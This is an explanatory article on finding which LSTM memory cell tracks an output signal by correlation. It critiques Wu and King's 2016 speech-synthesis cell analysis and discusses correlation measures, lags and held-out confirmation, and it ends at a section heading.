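# Finding which memory cell of a recurrent network tracks an output signal by correlating cell states with the signal

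## Memory cells and the speech study that correlated them with an output

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. Earlier events can affect a later output only through this memory, unless the current input repeats information about them. Researchers who want to understand a trained network therefore often ask what each entry in the vector represents. One method that takes little computation is to record every entry over time, correlate each recording with a signal that the network outputs, and pick the entry that matches best. Researchers then say that this memory cell "tracks" the signal.

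A cell tracks an output signal when the curve of its state resembles the curve of the signal. This resemblance does not show that the network uses the cell to produce the signal, and most of the method's difficulty lies in determining whether it does.

Wu and King (2016), in *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, compared the 256 memory cells of a speech synthesis network with one of its output channels and found that cell 120 had a correlation of 0.9 with that channel. Hydrologists have since made similar comparisons between the cells of networks that model river flow and the snow and soil water in the catchment.

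### How an LSTM updates its memory

Wu and King used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Training a recurrent network requires working out how an error at one step depends on what the network computed many steps earlier. In simpler recurrent networks, this dependence usually shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, which makes long-range patterns very hard to learn. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber addressed this with a memory cell that holds a protected value and gates that regulate what enters and leaves it. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another value. The network computes new gate values for every cell at every step.

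In the form that Wu and King used, the update at step $t$ runs as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + p_i \odot c_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + p_f \odot c_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_c x_t + R_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{cell state}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + p_o \odot c_t + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
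h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, each $W$ and $R$ is a matrix of learned weights, each $p$ and $b$ is a learned vector, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1.

The third line updates the memory cell. The forget gate multiplies the cell's old value, so despite the gate's name, a setting of 1 keeps the old value whole and a setting of 0 erases it. The input gate multiplies a proposed new contribution (the $\tanh$ term), and the cell adds the result to what remains of the old value. The output gate sets how much of the cell's value the rest of the network receives. The $p$ terms, known as peepholes, make each gate depend on the value stored in its own cell. Many LSTMs omit them, including the version in *Explaining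 and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019).

The original design had no forget gate. Felix Gers and colleagues added one in 2000 because the value stored in a cell that cannot discard anything may grow without limit and eventually break the network (van der Westhuizen and Lasenby, 2018, *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*).

An LSTM therefore carries two vectors forward, and it matters which of them one correlates. The cell state $c$ is the running store, and its values can go well outside the range from −1 to 1. The hidden state $h$ is a squashed and gated copy of it. Only $h$ reaches the other cells and the readout, the layer that computes the network's output. If the readout is a weighted sum, as it usually is in networks of this kind, then the direct contribution of cell $k$ to an output channel at step $t$ is

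$$ v_k \, o_{k,t} \tanh(c_{k,t}), $$

where $v_k$ is the readout weight that joins the two. A cell may follow a signal closely in $c$ and still contribute nothing to it, either because $v_k$ is close to zero or because the output gate is shut at the steps that matter. Wu and King correlated $c$.

### Why a memory cell tends to change slowly

In this example, a single cell starts at 0.5, and the proposed contributions over three steps are −0.8, 0.6 and −0.8. The table shows the cell's value under two settings of the gates.

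| Step | Proposal | Forget gate 0.95, input gate 0.05 | Forget gate 0.20, input gate 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.435 | −0.540 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.443 | 0.372 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 0.381 | −0.566 |

The first entry under the high forget gate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × (−0.8) = 0.435, and the others are calculated the same way. The cell with a forget gate of 0.95 drifts down a little as the proposals swing back and forth, while the cell with a forget gate of 0.20 swings with them. After three steps, 86% of the starting value remains in the first cell's total, compared with less than 1% in the second's.

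A cell changes slowly only if its forget gate is high and little is written to it at each step. With the forget gate at 0.95 and the input gate at 0.80, the same proposals would take the cell to −0.165, 0.323 and −0.333, because each step adds a large new contribution to the old value. Some designs set the input gate to one minus the forget gate, so that when one is high the other is low.

How long a memory cell keeps a value depends steeply on how close its forget gate is to 1. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby work through two cases in which nothing new is added to the cell. With the forget gate at about 0.73, a common starting value, only about 4% of the stored value remains after ten steps, while 97% remains after twenty steps with the gate at 0.9987. As a rule of thumb, the stored value falls to about a third in $1/(1-f)$ steps, where $f$ is the value of the forget gate. For a gate of 0.95,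 that is 20 steps. Each step in Wu and King's data is 5 milliseconds, so 20 steps last a tenth of a second, roughly the length of a speech sound.

Many output signals are slow too, and two slow curves can correlate strongly without having anything to do with each other.

### The speech network

In 2016 many speech synthesisers worked in three stages. A text front end described the linguistic context of every short slice of the sentence, an acoustic model turned that description into numbers that specify the sound, and a vocoder built the waveform from those numbers. Wu and King studied the acoustic model. Recent studies had found that LSTMs worked better as acoustic models than feed-forward networks, which treat each slice separately, but researchers had little understanding of why. Wu and King examined the cells and gates of a trained LSTM to learn what makes it a good model of speech sequences,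 and removed components to learn which matter most.

The study used recordings of one British male speaker, with 2,400 utterances for training, 70 for development and 72 for testing. The researchers divided the speech into frames 5 milliseconds apart, so a three-second sentence becomes about 600 time steps. Each frame had 601 input features, of which 592 were yes-or-no features describing the linguistic context, such as the identity of the current phoneme (a basic sound unit of a language) and its neighbours, the part of speech, and the phoneme's position in its syllable, word and phrase. The other nine were numbers giving the frame's position, for instance within its phoneme.

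Three feed-forward layers of 512 units each processed these features, followed by a layer of 256 LSTM units. For every frame, the network predicted 60 mel-cepstral coefficients, 25 numbers for the noisiness of the voice in different frequency bands, the pitch, and how each of these was changing. It also predicted a yes-or-no value for whether the vocal cords were vibrating. Wu and King (2016) used the same kind of input and output in a companion paper, *Improving Trajectory Modelling for DNN-based Speech Synthesis by using Stacked Bottleneck Features*. They count 259 output features and describe the last layer as a linear regression, meaning a weighted sum of the hidden state.

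Speech synthesis methods have since changed. Yoshimura, Takaki and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding a Differentiable Mel-cepstral Synthesis Filter to a Neural Speech Synthesis System*, identify WaveNet (2016) as the first successful neural model of the waveform itself and note that such models outperform the older linear vocoder filters. Their own system still used mel-cepstral coefficients because these make the voice easier to control, and its acoustic model still contained two LSTM layers.

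### The first mel-cepstral coefficient and cell 120

The coefficients need some explanation, because the meaning of the 0.9 depends on them. Vowels and consonants differ in how their energy is spread over low and high frequencies. The smooth outline of that spread within a short frame is the spectral envelope, and mel-cepstral coefficients describe it compactly. Yoshimura and colleagues define the envelope as the exponential of a sum over the coefficients. If one takes the logarithm of its size and writes $a_m$ for the coefficients, this becomes

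$$ \log |H| = a_0 + a_1 \cos\tilde\omega + a_2 \cos 2\tilde\omega + \dots + a_M \cos M\tilde\omega , $$

where $\tilde\omega$ is frequency on a warped scale that runs from 0 at the bottom of the spectrum to $\pi$ at the top. Coefficient 0 multiplies a constant, so raising it lifts the whole spectrum and makes the frame louder. Coefficient 1 multiplies a curve that falls from +1 at the lowest frequency to −1 at the highest, so it sets the tilt between bass and treble. Each further coefficient adds finer ripples. *On a cepstrum-based speech detector robust to white noise* gives the same reading: coefficient 0 behaves much like short-time energy, and coefficient 1 reflects overall tilt, with low values suggesting the hiss of sounds like "s".

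Wu and King correlated the cell states with the "first" coefficient but do not say whether they count from 0 or 1. Engineers often drop coefficient 0 when they extract speech features, as *Bridging Biological Hearing and Neuromorphic Computing* (2026) notes, because it is the average log-energy and carries little information about the speaker. A synthesiser, however, needs the loudness, and Wu and King list no separate output for it. Their 60 coefficients therefore very probably run from 0 to 59, so "first" could mean either coefficient 0 (loudness) or coefficient 1 (tilt).

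Wu and King reasoned that a memory cell, which is supposed to maintain its state over time, could store the trend of the trajectory that the network has to predict. They computed the correlation between the cell states and the trajectory of the first coefficient, and cell 120 had the highest correlation, at 0.9. Their plot offsets the two curves for legibility and shows much the same rises and falls in both. They concluded that the cell state tracks the shape of the trajectory. They believed this was the first visual analysis of an LSTM that predicts speech parameters, although others had already identified interpretable cells by eye in networks trained on text.

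If the 0.9 is a Pearson correlation, as is usual, a straight line fitted from cell 120 to the coefficient would account for 81% of the coefficient's variance over the frames used in the calculation. The network's design doesn't require such a close match from one cell, since the readout can compute the coefficient from any mixture of the 256 hidden values. The 259 output channels also couldn't each have their own cell, because there are only 256 cells.

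### What removing the gates showed

For the same network, Wu and King also plotted the forget gates, averaged over all 256 cells, against the phoneme boundaries in a stretch of speech. The average peaks at the boundaries and declines within each phoneme. A high forget gate preserves a cell's old value, so on average the cells keep most of their content at a boundary and lose more of it as the phoneme continues. Wu and King take this as a sign that the gates capture the temporal structure of speech, but add that it is not surprising, because the input features explicitly encode where the phonemes begin and end. The average does not show how the forget gate of cell 120 behaves.

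They then built versions of the network that each lacked one component, removing a gate by fixing its value at 1. Two other versions used different designs. One was the gated recurrent unit (GRU), an established alternative with fewer gates and no separate cell state. The other was their own simplified LSTM, which keeps only the forget gate and uses one minus its value as the input gate.

They scored each version in two ways. The first, mel-cepstral distortion, measures in decibels how far the generated coefficients are from those of the natural recording, and lower is better. *Speech Synthesis with Mixed Emotions* (2022) calls it a widely adopted metric. For the second, 30 paid native speakers of English each heard 20 pairs of utterances and chose the more natural one, with a neutral answer allowed.

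| Version | Distortion (dB) | Parameters in the recurrent layer | Listeners preferring full LSTM / this version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 4.14 | 788,224 | |
| No input gate | 4.18 | 591,104 | 46.7 / 42.3 |
| No output gate | 4.14 | 591,104 | 40.7 / 47.8 |
| No forget gate | 4.68 | 591,104 | 74.3 / 20.3 |
| No peepholes | 4.14 | 787,456 | 44.0 / 45.3 |
| GRU | 4.17 | 590,592 | 47.8 / 42.7 |
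| Simplified LSTM | 4.19 | 393,728 | 46.5 / 45.3 |

Only removing the forget gate clearly made the speech worse. No other comparison with the full LSTM showed a significant preference, and Wu and King conclude that the forget gate is the only critical component for this task. Their simplified LSTM halves the size of the recurrent layer and cuts the time to generate the 142 development and test utterances from 214 to 154 seconds. In a direct comparison, listeners preferred the version without peepholes to the simplified LSTM by 51.7% to 40.5%, which is significant by Wu and King's own threshold, so their claim that the simplified LSTM is as good as any of the other systems is slightly generous.

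The result for the forget gate agrees with much other work. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, ran 5,400 training experiments on speech recognition, handwriting and music, and found that removing the forget gate hurt performance on all three. Removing the input or the output gate also hurt performance on speech recognition and handwriting, whereas Wu and King saw no significant loss from removing either. *Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sequence Modeling* (2023) reports a large drop when a later recurrent language model loses its forget gate. But which gates matter depends on the task. In at least one case, an LSTM that predicted brain images from text, the network seemed to do better without forget gates (*Bridging LSTM Architecture and the Neural Dynamics during Reading*, 2016).

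These experiments do not test the claim about cell 120. Fixing the forget gate at 1 changes all 256 cells together. The damage shows that a network makes worse speech when none of its cells can discard their past, and this would be so whether or not any single cell resembled the first coefficient. Each version is also a separate network with its own learned weights, so there is no reason to expect cell 120 in the version without a forget gate to have the same function as cell 120 in another version.

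Comparing LSTMs with feed-forward networks, which have no memory cells, bears more directly on whether the memory is needed. In the companion paper, Wu and King reported a distortion of 4.05 dB for a larger LSTM and 4.19 dB for a plain feed-forward network. A feed-forward network that also received compressed summaries of neighbouring frames, and was trained to minimise the error over whole trajectories, reached 3.97 dB, and listeners preferred it to the LSTM by 50% to 35%. In the benchmarks in *Merlin*, Wu, Watts and King's (2016) description of their open-source synthesis toolkit, the gap between a feed-forward network and an LSTM was smaller, at 4.09 against 4.03 dB, although listeners rated the LSTM as significantly more natural.

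The 601 input features describe the current sound and the position within it, so they already determine much of the acoustic output. Cell 120 might follow the first coefficient because it stores the trend, as Wu and King suggest, or because the same inputs drive both frame by frame, with little storage involved. A correlation of 0.9 doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### What is missing around the 0.9

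Wu and King had four pages to cover the cell analysis and several other results, and the cell analysis was an illustration. Still, the paper leaves out most of the information a reader would need to rely on the number.

They do not report how many utterances they used to compute the correlation. They may have used only the single stretch of speech in the plot, or all 72 test sentences. A correlation of 0.9 over a few hundred frames is much weaker evidence than the same correlation over tens of thousands.

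It is also unclear whether the cell was compared with the coefficient measured from the natural recording or the one the network generated. If the target was the natural coefficient, the network's prediction errors limit how well any cell can match it. If it was the generated one, part of the agreement comes from the readout, which computes the coefficient from the hidden states. Wu and King also smoothed the network's predictions over the whole utterance before passing them to the vocoder. If the cell was compared with the smoothed curve, the value at each frame depends partly on predictions for later frames, which the cell has not yet processed.

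Wu and King also do not report the correlations of the other 255 cells. Cell 120 would be special if the next-highest correlation were 0.4, but if twenty cells were above 0.85, the signal would be spread across the layer and cell 120 would only happen to rank first. They do not say whether a strongly negative correlation would have counted, though a readout can use an inverted copy of the signal just as well by giving it a negative weight. They report no correlations between cell 120 and the other 258 output features.

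The study reports no baseline for chance, such as the best correlation that 256 cells of an untrained network would reach, or the best match with the coefficient from a different sentence. It also doesn't include an ablation of cell 120, which would remove the cell's influence and measure how the speech changes. It doesn't report the cell's readout weight for the first coefficient either, though that would take only a line to print.

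Wu and colleagues released their toolkit with code for the LSTM variants and benchmarked it on a freely available corpus. Its description matches that of the corpus in the cell study, including the split into 2,400, 70 and 72 utterances. Anybody can train a similar network and repeat the analysis with the controls. This would not recover the original cell 120, but it would show whether a new network also has a cell that follows the first coefficient this closely, and how far that cell's correlation exceeds those of the other cells.

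Anyone repeating the study in this way would need to answer three questions. The first is whether the match is better than chance, given that both curves may change slowly and that cell 120 is the best match among 256 cells. The second is whether the cell tracks the first coefficient specifically, or follows voicing, pitch or the alternation of speech and silence equally well. The third is whether the network uses the cell, so that altering only cell 120 would change the generated coefficient.

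## Recording the states and ranking the cells

The ranking orders all the cells by how closely each follows the target signal on sequences held out from training. Several choices in this procedure can change which cell ranks first.

```
choose the target y
split the held-out sequences into SEARCH and CONFIRM

for each sequence s in SEARCH:
    run the network with dropout switched off
    store c, h and y at every step
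    delete padding and the first W steps

for each cell k:
    for each lag L from -M to M:
        for each sequence s:
            r[s] = pearson(c[k] at step t+L, y at step t), over all t
        score[k, L] = average of r[s]
    best[k] = the score with the largest absolute value

rank the cells by |best[k]|
plot the top cells against y
recompute the top cell's score on CONFIRM, at the lag already chosen
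```

`W` is the number of start-up steps to discard and `M` is the largest time shift to try. The ranking uses absolute values because the readout can use an inverted copy of the signal just as well.

### Choosing the target

The target can be the network's own output or the true signal that the network learned to predict. These differ wherever the network makes errors, which may be large. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained two LSTMs of 10 cells each, one for a river basin with heavy snow and one for a basin with none, to predict daily river flow from the previous 365 days of weather. In the test period, the squared prediction errors were about 24% and 28% of the variance of the measured flow (Nash-Sutcliffe efficiencies of 0.76 and 0.72).

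An efficiency of 0.76 implies a correlation of at least 0.87 between the predicted and the measured flow. If it is exactly 0.87, a cell that copies the prediction perfectly would have a correlation of 1 with the prediction but only 0.87 with the measurement.

For a claim about how the network produces its output, the cell states should be correlated with the output taken directly from the readout. Wu and King normalised their acoustic features before training and restored the original mean and variance when generating speech, which doesn't affect a correlation, but they also smoothed the trajectories, which does. For a claim that the network has picked up some quantity in the world, the measured quantity is the better target.

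Sometimes nobody has measured the quantity. The river data contained no observations of snow or soil water, so Kratzert and colleagues used values from an established simulation model of the same basins. They call this "far from optimal" but assume that the model gets the trends right. Their correlations therefore measure how well a memory cell agrees with that model, whose errors may be similar to the network's.

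### Recording c, h and the gates

The cell state is slightly awkward to obtain with standard software because, as *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) points out, it is not an output of the recurrent layer. The usual fast LSTM in the PyTorch library returns the hidden state for every step but the cell state only for the last one.

NeuralHydrology's *CustomLSTM*, a tutorial for a library of river models, works around this by training the fast version, copying its weights into a slower version that returns the cell state, hidden state and all the gates at every step, and checking that the two versions' predictions match to within about 0.00001. Dropout, which randomly zeroes values during training, has to be off while recording, or the outputs will contain noise that the network doesn't produce in normal use. Storage is rarely a problem. For 72 utterances of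 600 frames each, the cell and hidden states of 256 cells take up about 90 megabytes.

Researchers have correlated and plotted both cell states and hidden states. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, a tool for viewing cell states, hidden states or gates, and found the cell states easier to work with. The cell state is the natural choice for studying what the network stores, but the hidden state is better for studying what reaches the output, because the squashing function and the output gate can remove much of a cell's variation. For example, when a cell's value rises from 2 to 4, its squashed value rises only from 0.964 to 0.999.

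The gates are worth storing too, although they rarely make good targets. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Andrej Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Fei-Fei Li measured how often each gate in their text networks was nearly fully open or shut, and found many forget gates that were often close to 1. The same measurement on cell 120 would help show whether it stored the coefficient's trend or merely followed the inputs. A forget gate usually near 0 would suggest that the cell followed the inputs.

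### Start-up steps and alignment

An LSTM normally begins each sequence with its memory set to zero, which Arras and colleagues explicitly assume in their analysis. Over the first steps, many cells move away from zero together, whatever the sequence contains. If the target also has a regular opening, such as the silence before a sentence, this early movement raises the cells' correlation with the target.

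The number of steps to delete depends on the forget gates. By the earlier rule of thumb, the influence of the starting value falls to about 5% in $3/(1-f)$ steps. For a forget gate of 0.95, this means deleting 60 steps, or 0.3 seconds of speech. For a gate of 0.9987, it means deleting more than 2,000 steps, which is longer than most sentences. It is then better to delete a modest number of steps and report the ranking with and without those steps.

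In river models, the network makes each day's prediction from its own 365-day window, so NeuralHydrology takes only the last cell state of each window and assigns it to the day of the prediction. Each recorded state therefore follows 364 warm-up steps. Neighbouring points on the resulting curve come from separate runs of the network, although the curve looks like one continuous recording.

In a single continuous run, the cell's state at step $t$ has to line up with the target's value at step $t$. One common mistake is to include the initial zero state as the first entry, which shifts the states by one step relative to the target. Another is to leave in the zeros that software adds to make short sequences as long as the others. These padded stretches are flat in both series and can inflate the correlation considerably.

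### Pearson's r and what it ignores

For a cell with values $c_t$ and a target with values $y_t$, Pearson's correlation is

$$ r = \frac{\sum_t (c_t - \bar c)(y_t - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (c_t - \bar c)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t - \bar y)^2}} , $$

where $\bar c$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over time. The top of the fraction is positive when the two series tend to be above their averages at the same steps. The bottom rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1.

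Subtracting the averages removes any constant offset, and dividing by the spread removes the scale. A cell that varies between 0.10 and 0.12 can therefore have a correlation of 1 with a coefficient that varies between −5 and 5. This is convenient because the readout can multiply a cell by any weight and add any constant, but it also means that $r$ doesn't show whether the cell varies enough to matter.

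Pearson's $r$ also ignores the order of the steps. If the cell and target values are shuffled in the same way, so that each pair stays together, $r$ doesn't change. It therefore doesn't distinguish 600 independent frames from 600 frames that trace a few slow movements.

The correlation is undefined for a cell whose state never changes, because the formula divides by the cell's standard deviation, which is zero. *Adaptive Sensing of Continuous Physical Systems for Machine Learning* (2026) notes this for readout weights that stay fixed over time. The ranking should list such cells as undefined, because some software returns an error value that sorts to the top.

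The square of $r$ gives the share of variance explained, as with the 81% for cell 120. What remains, measured as a standard deviation, is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the target's own:

| r | Share of variance | Leftover standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

At Wu and King's correlation of 0.9, a prediction from the cell alone would typically miss the coefficient by 44% of its usual variation. This is a close match for a single cell, but not close enough for a speech synthesiser to use the cell in place of the coefficient. Kratzert and colleagues display correlations above 0.5, a level at which the cell reduces the typical error by only 13%.

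### One correlation per sequence, or one over all of them

With several sequences, one can calculate $r$ within each and average the results, or join the sequences end to end and calculate a single $r$. These two methods can give completely different results.

If the target runs 1, 2, 3 in one sequence and 11, 12, 13 in another, while the cell runs 3, 2, 1 and then 13, 12, 11, $r$ is −1 within each sequence but 0.95 when all six steps are pooled. The pooled value is high because the cell is higher in the sequence where the target is higher, and this difference in level outweighs their opposite movement within each sequence.

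The correlation can also be high within each sequence but low when the sequences are pooled. If the cell runs 1, 2, 3 in both sequences, its correlation with the same targets is 1 within each and 0.16 pooled. The cell follows the target's changes within each sequence but not the difference in level between sequences. The readout uses the same weight and constant for every sequence, so it could not recover the target from this cell alone.

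Kratzert and colleagues calculated the correlation within each test sample, then averaged over samples. *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (2026), which ranks the units of a recurrent network by their contribution to a rotating pattern of activity, joins the recordings across trials and time before its analysis. Wu and King don't say which they did. The correlation within each sequence is the relevant one for claiming that a cell tracks a signal's movement. The correlation across pooled sequences is also informative. If it is much higher, the cell probably encodes something that stays fixed within a sequence, such as the size of a river basin in a network trained on many rivers.

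Averaging gives every sequence's $r$ equal weight, even though $r$ is erratic when the sequence is short or the target hardly changes. One remedy is to subtract each sequence's average from the cell state and the target, pool the differences across sequences, and compute a single $r$. This gives the correct value, −1, in the first example. It also gives long and varied sequences more influence on the result.

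An average over river samples is also less reliable than it looks, because the samples overlap. Kratzert and colleagues had about 13 years of test data. Taking one 365-day window for each day gives well over 4,000 windows, but neighbouring windows share 364 of their 365 days.

### Delays between the cell and the target

A cell may track the target accurately but with a delay. Suppose the target is a sine wave with a period of 40 frames and the cell's state is an exact but delayed copy of it. The correlation is 0.71 at a delay of 5 frames, 0 at 10 frames, and −1 at 20 frames, where the state looks like an inverted copy with no delay.

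Delays of this size are quite likely in memory cells. The slow cell from the earlier example has its forget gate at 0.95 and its input gate at 0.05. If the proposed contributions are the sine wave itself, the cell holds a running average of recent values, which lags behind the signal by about 7.5 frames. The correlation is then only 0.38, although the cell stores nothing except the target. Shifting the recording back by 7 or 8 frames raises the correlation to more than 0.99.

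A cell's state can also change before the output does. In a snowy river basin, precipitation accumulates through the winter and reaches the river in spring. Kratzert and colleagues traced the network's predictions back to its inputs and found that weather from as long as 140 to 150 days earlier still influenced the predicted flow in the melting season. A cell that tracks the amount of snow would peak well before the river does, so its correlation with the same day's flow might be weak.

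It is therefore sensible to calculate the correlation over a range of lags and keep the best. The range should be based on knowledge of the task, perhaps 10 frames either way for speech sounds and several months for snow. If the target oscillates regularly, the range should stay below half its period, because a longer delay can be mistaken for a change of sign.

Every lag tested adds another chance of finding a good match by accident. Searching 256 cells at 21 lags means choosing the best of 5,376 correlations. Even a river model with 10 cells gives 3,010 correlations if the lags run up to 150 days in both directions. These correlations are not independent, since neighbouring lags give similar values, but any test against chance must still repeat the same search over lags.

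The score at zero lag should appear next to the best score across lags. Since the readout uses only the current hidden state, a cell that matches the output only after a five-frame delay holds a record of what the network has already produced, and the match is not evidence that the cell helped produce it.

### Other measures of similarity

Pearson's $r$ measures linear association, and a few extreme values can dominate it. If two unrelated series of 100 values share one spike of 20 standard deviations, their correlation is about 0.80. River flow has peaks like this, so a cell that responds only to floods may outrank one that tracks the flow for the rest of the year.

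Spearman's rank correlation avoids the problem by replacing each value with its rank, from smallest to largest, and calculating Pearson's $r$ on the ranks. The shared spike then counts only as the highest rank in both series, and the correlation drops to about 0.03. Spearman's correlation is also 1 whenever the cell's state always rises with the target, even if the relation is curved. For example, if the target is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the cell's state is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, Pearson's $r$ is 0.93 and Spearman's is 1. This makes Spearman's correlation suitable for skewed targets and for cells that level off at high values.

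Neither measure detects a relation that turns back on itself. If the target takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and the cell holds their squares, both correlations are 0, even though the target determines the cell completely. Mutual information does detect it. This quantity measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$ I(c;y) = \sum_{c,y} p(c,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c,y)}{p(c)\,p(y)} . $$

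Here $p(c,y)$ is the share of steps at which the cell has value $c$ and the target has value $y$, and $p(c)$ and $p(y)$ are the shares for each value alone. In the example, the mutual information is 1.52 bits, out of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the target exactly. For two normally distributed variables, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to mutual information of 1.2 bits.

Estimating mutual information for continuous values requires sorting the data into bins, and the estimate is then too high when data are scarce. With 10 bins for each variable and 600 independent frames, the excess is about 0.1 bits, and it grows when neighbouring frames resemble each other. Mutual information also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a cell rises or falls with the signal. More importantly, a readout that takes a weighted sum of hidden values can't recover a signal from its square, so a cell with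 high mutual information and no correlation is probably not a direct source of the output. It may still matter to other cells, whose gates can respond to it nonlinearly.

Some target signals are either on or off, such as whether the vocal cords are vibrating. The Karpathy study found cells that stayed on inside quotation marks or comments in computer code. Some of these cells tracked passages much longer than 100 characters, although training passed error signals back over at most 100 characters.

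Pearson's $r$ still works for such targets, but its size depends on how often the target is on. Suppose a cell's average is two standard deviations higher when the target is on, with the same spread in both states. Then $r$ is 0.71 if the target is on half the time, but 0.20 if it is on for 1% of the steps, although the cell separates the two states equally well. This does not affect the ranking of cells against one target, but it makes comparisons between targets misleading.

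A common alternative is the AUC, the probability that the cell's value is higher at a random "on" step than at a random "off" step. With normally distributed values, it is 0.92 in both of these cases. Pearson's $r$ does better in systematic tests, although this result makes the AUC seem preferable for rare targets.

### Which measures pass basic checks

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 measures that researchers use, or could use, to judge whether a description fits a unit in a neural network. Here, a description is a list of labels marking the inputs where a feature is present. They reasoned that a good measure should give a lower score when the description becomes too narrow or too broad. They narrowed descriptions by removing half of the "present" labels at random, and broadened them by adding "present" labels at random until there were twice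 as many.

They ran both checks on units from image and language networks, and on idealised units that were active exactly when the feature was present. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of the units in every version of the checks. Only five measures passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

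On the real units, Pearson's score fell in 99.4% of cases when labels were missing and in 99.9% when there were extra labels. Spearman's score fell in 64% and 49% of cases, respectively. The AUC failed both for predicting the unit's activity from the labels and for predicting the labels from the activity.

Rare features explain most of the failures. Suppose a cell is on during exactly one step in a thousand, and half of the labels for the feature it follows are deleted. Pearson's $r$ falls from 1 to about 0.71, but the AUC falls by less than 0.001 because the mislabelled steps are so few compared with the steps when the cell is off. In the idealised tests, both Spearman and the AUC passed when the feature was present in at least 10% of inputs.

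A second experiment used units whose role was known in advance, mostly in the final layer of classifiers. It tested whether each measure ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Pearson's $r$ scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87 and AUPRC at 0.84, while Spearman correlation scored only 0.09.

Cosine similarity is Pearson's $r$ without the subtraction of the averages. This makes it a poor choice for ranking cells, because an LSTM cell's state may well hover around a value far from zero. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one network, the cosine measure's score fell below 0.05, while the score for Pearson's $r$ did not change.

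The choice of data mattered as much as the formula. Some studies save effort by taking half of their samples from the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. With that sampling, Pearson's $r$ failed the check for descriptions that are too broad. The equivalent mistake with memory cells is to calculate the correlation only over stretches where the cell is active or the match looks good. The correlation should cover every step left after removing the start-up and padding.

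These results support Pearson's $r$ as the default, with some reservations. The checks used on/off labels on images and text, not slow continuous curves, and Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing them as necessary but not sufficient. Spearman's poor results come largely from the many inputs on which the unit is inactive and the feature absent. They are no reason to avoid ranks for a mel-cepstral coefficient, which has a value at every frame. For speech coefficients or river flow, it makes sense to rank by Pearson's $r$ and use Spearman's to check for extreme values. For rare on/off targets, AUPRC or F1 is a good second measure. F1 combines the share of the target's "on" steps that the cell detects with the share of the cell's "on" steps that are correct, but it requires a threshold for when the cell counts as on.

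Other researchers rank cells without choosing a target signal. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) ranked LSTM cells by their responses to a sudden step and a sine wave. This method can identify slow or oscillating cells that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't connect them with a particular output signal.

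### Plotting the top cells and confirming the winner

A plot can reveal problems that a correlation score doesn't show, such as a high correlation that depends on one flood. Strobelt and colleagues argue against the common heatmap, in which each row is a cell and colour represents its value. Colour is hard to read precisely, and the layout draws attention to neighbouring rows, although the order of the cells is arbitrary. Line plots work better for a handful of cells. It helps to rescale the cell and the target to the same average and spread, flip the cell if its correlation is negative, and plot several sequences, including some with low scores.

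Averaging the recordings before correlating them with the signal can be misleading. *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction* (2026) describes an LSTM with 64 hidden units that predicts the stress in a material as it deforms. Its heatmap, averaged over the test simulations, changes sharply near steps 25, 50 and 75, when the loading direction changes in every simulation. Some units stay active throughout, and the researchers suggest that these encode the accumulated permanent deformation. But averaging preserves changes that occur at the same steps in every simulation and tends to cancel differences between simulations, so the heatmap can't show whether a unit tracks the deformation in an individual simulation.

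The last step is to recalculate the top cell's correlation on sequences that weren't used to choose it. The best of 256 scores is usually somewhat too high, because the top cell tends to rank first partly by chance. The cell, lag and sign all have to stay fixed, since choosing them again on the new sequences would reintroduce this bias. The split should be between whole sequences, or between separate years for a river, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical.

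In *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* (2026), the researchers chose the two components, each a combination of hidden units, that best matched their target variables on up to 300,000 training states, then kept the same two for up to 250,000 held-out states. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) applies a stricter condition to its 50 units, accepting a candidate only if its average curves from even-numbered and odd-numbered trials agree better than 99% of shuffled comparisons do. Kratzert and colleagues, by contrast, used the same 13 years of test data for all their experiments, so they did not independently confirm the correlation of their best snow cell.

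## Testing the top correlation against chance

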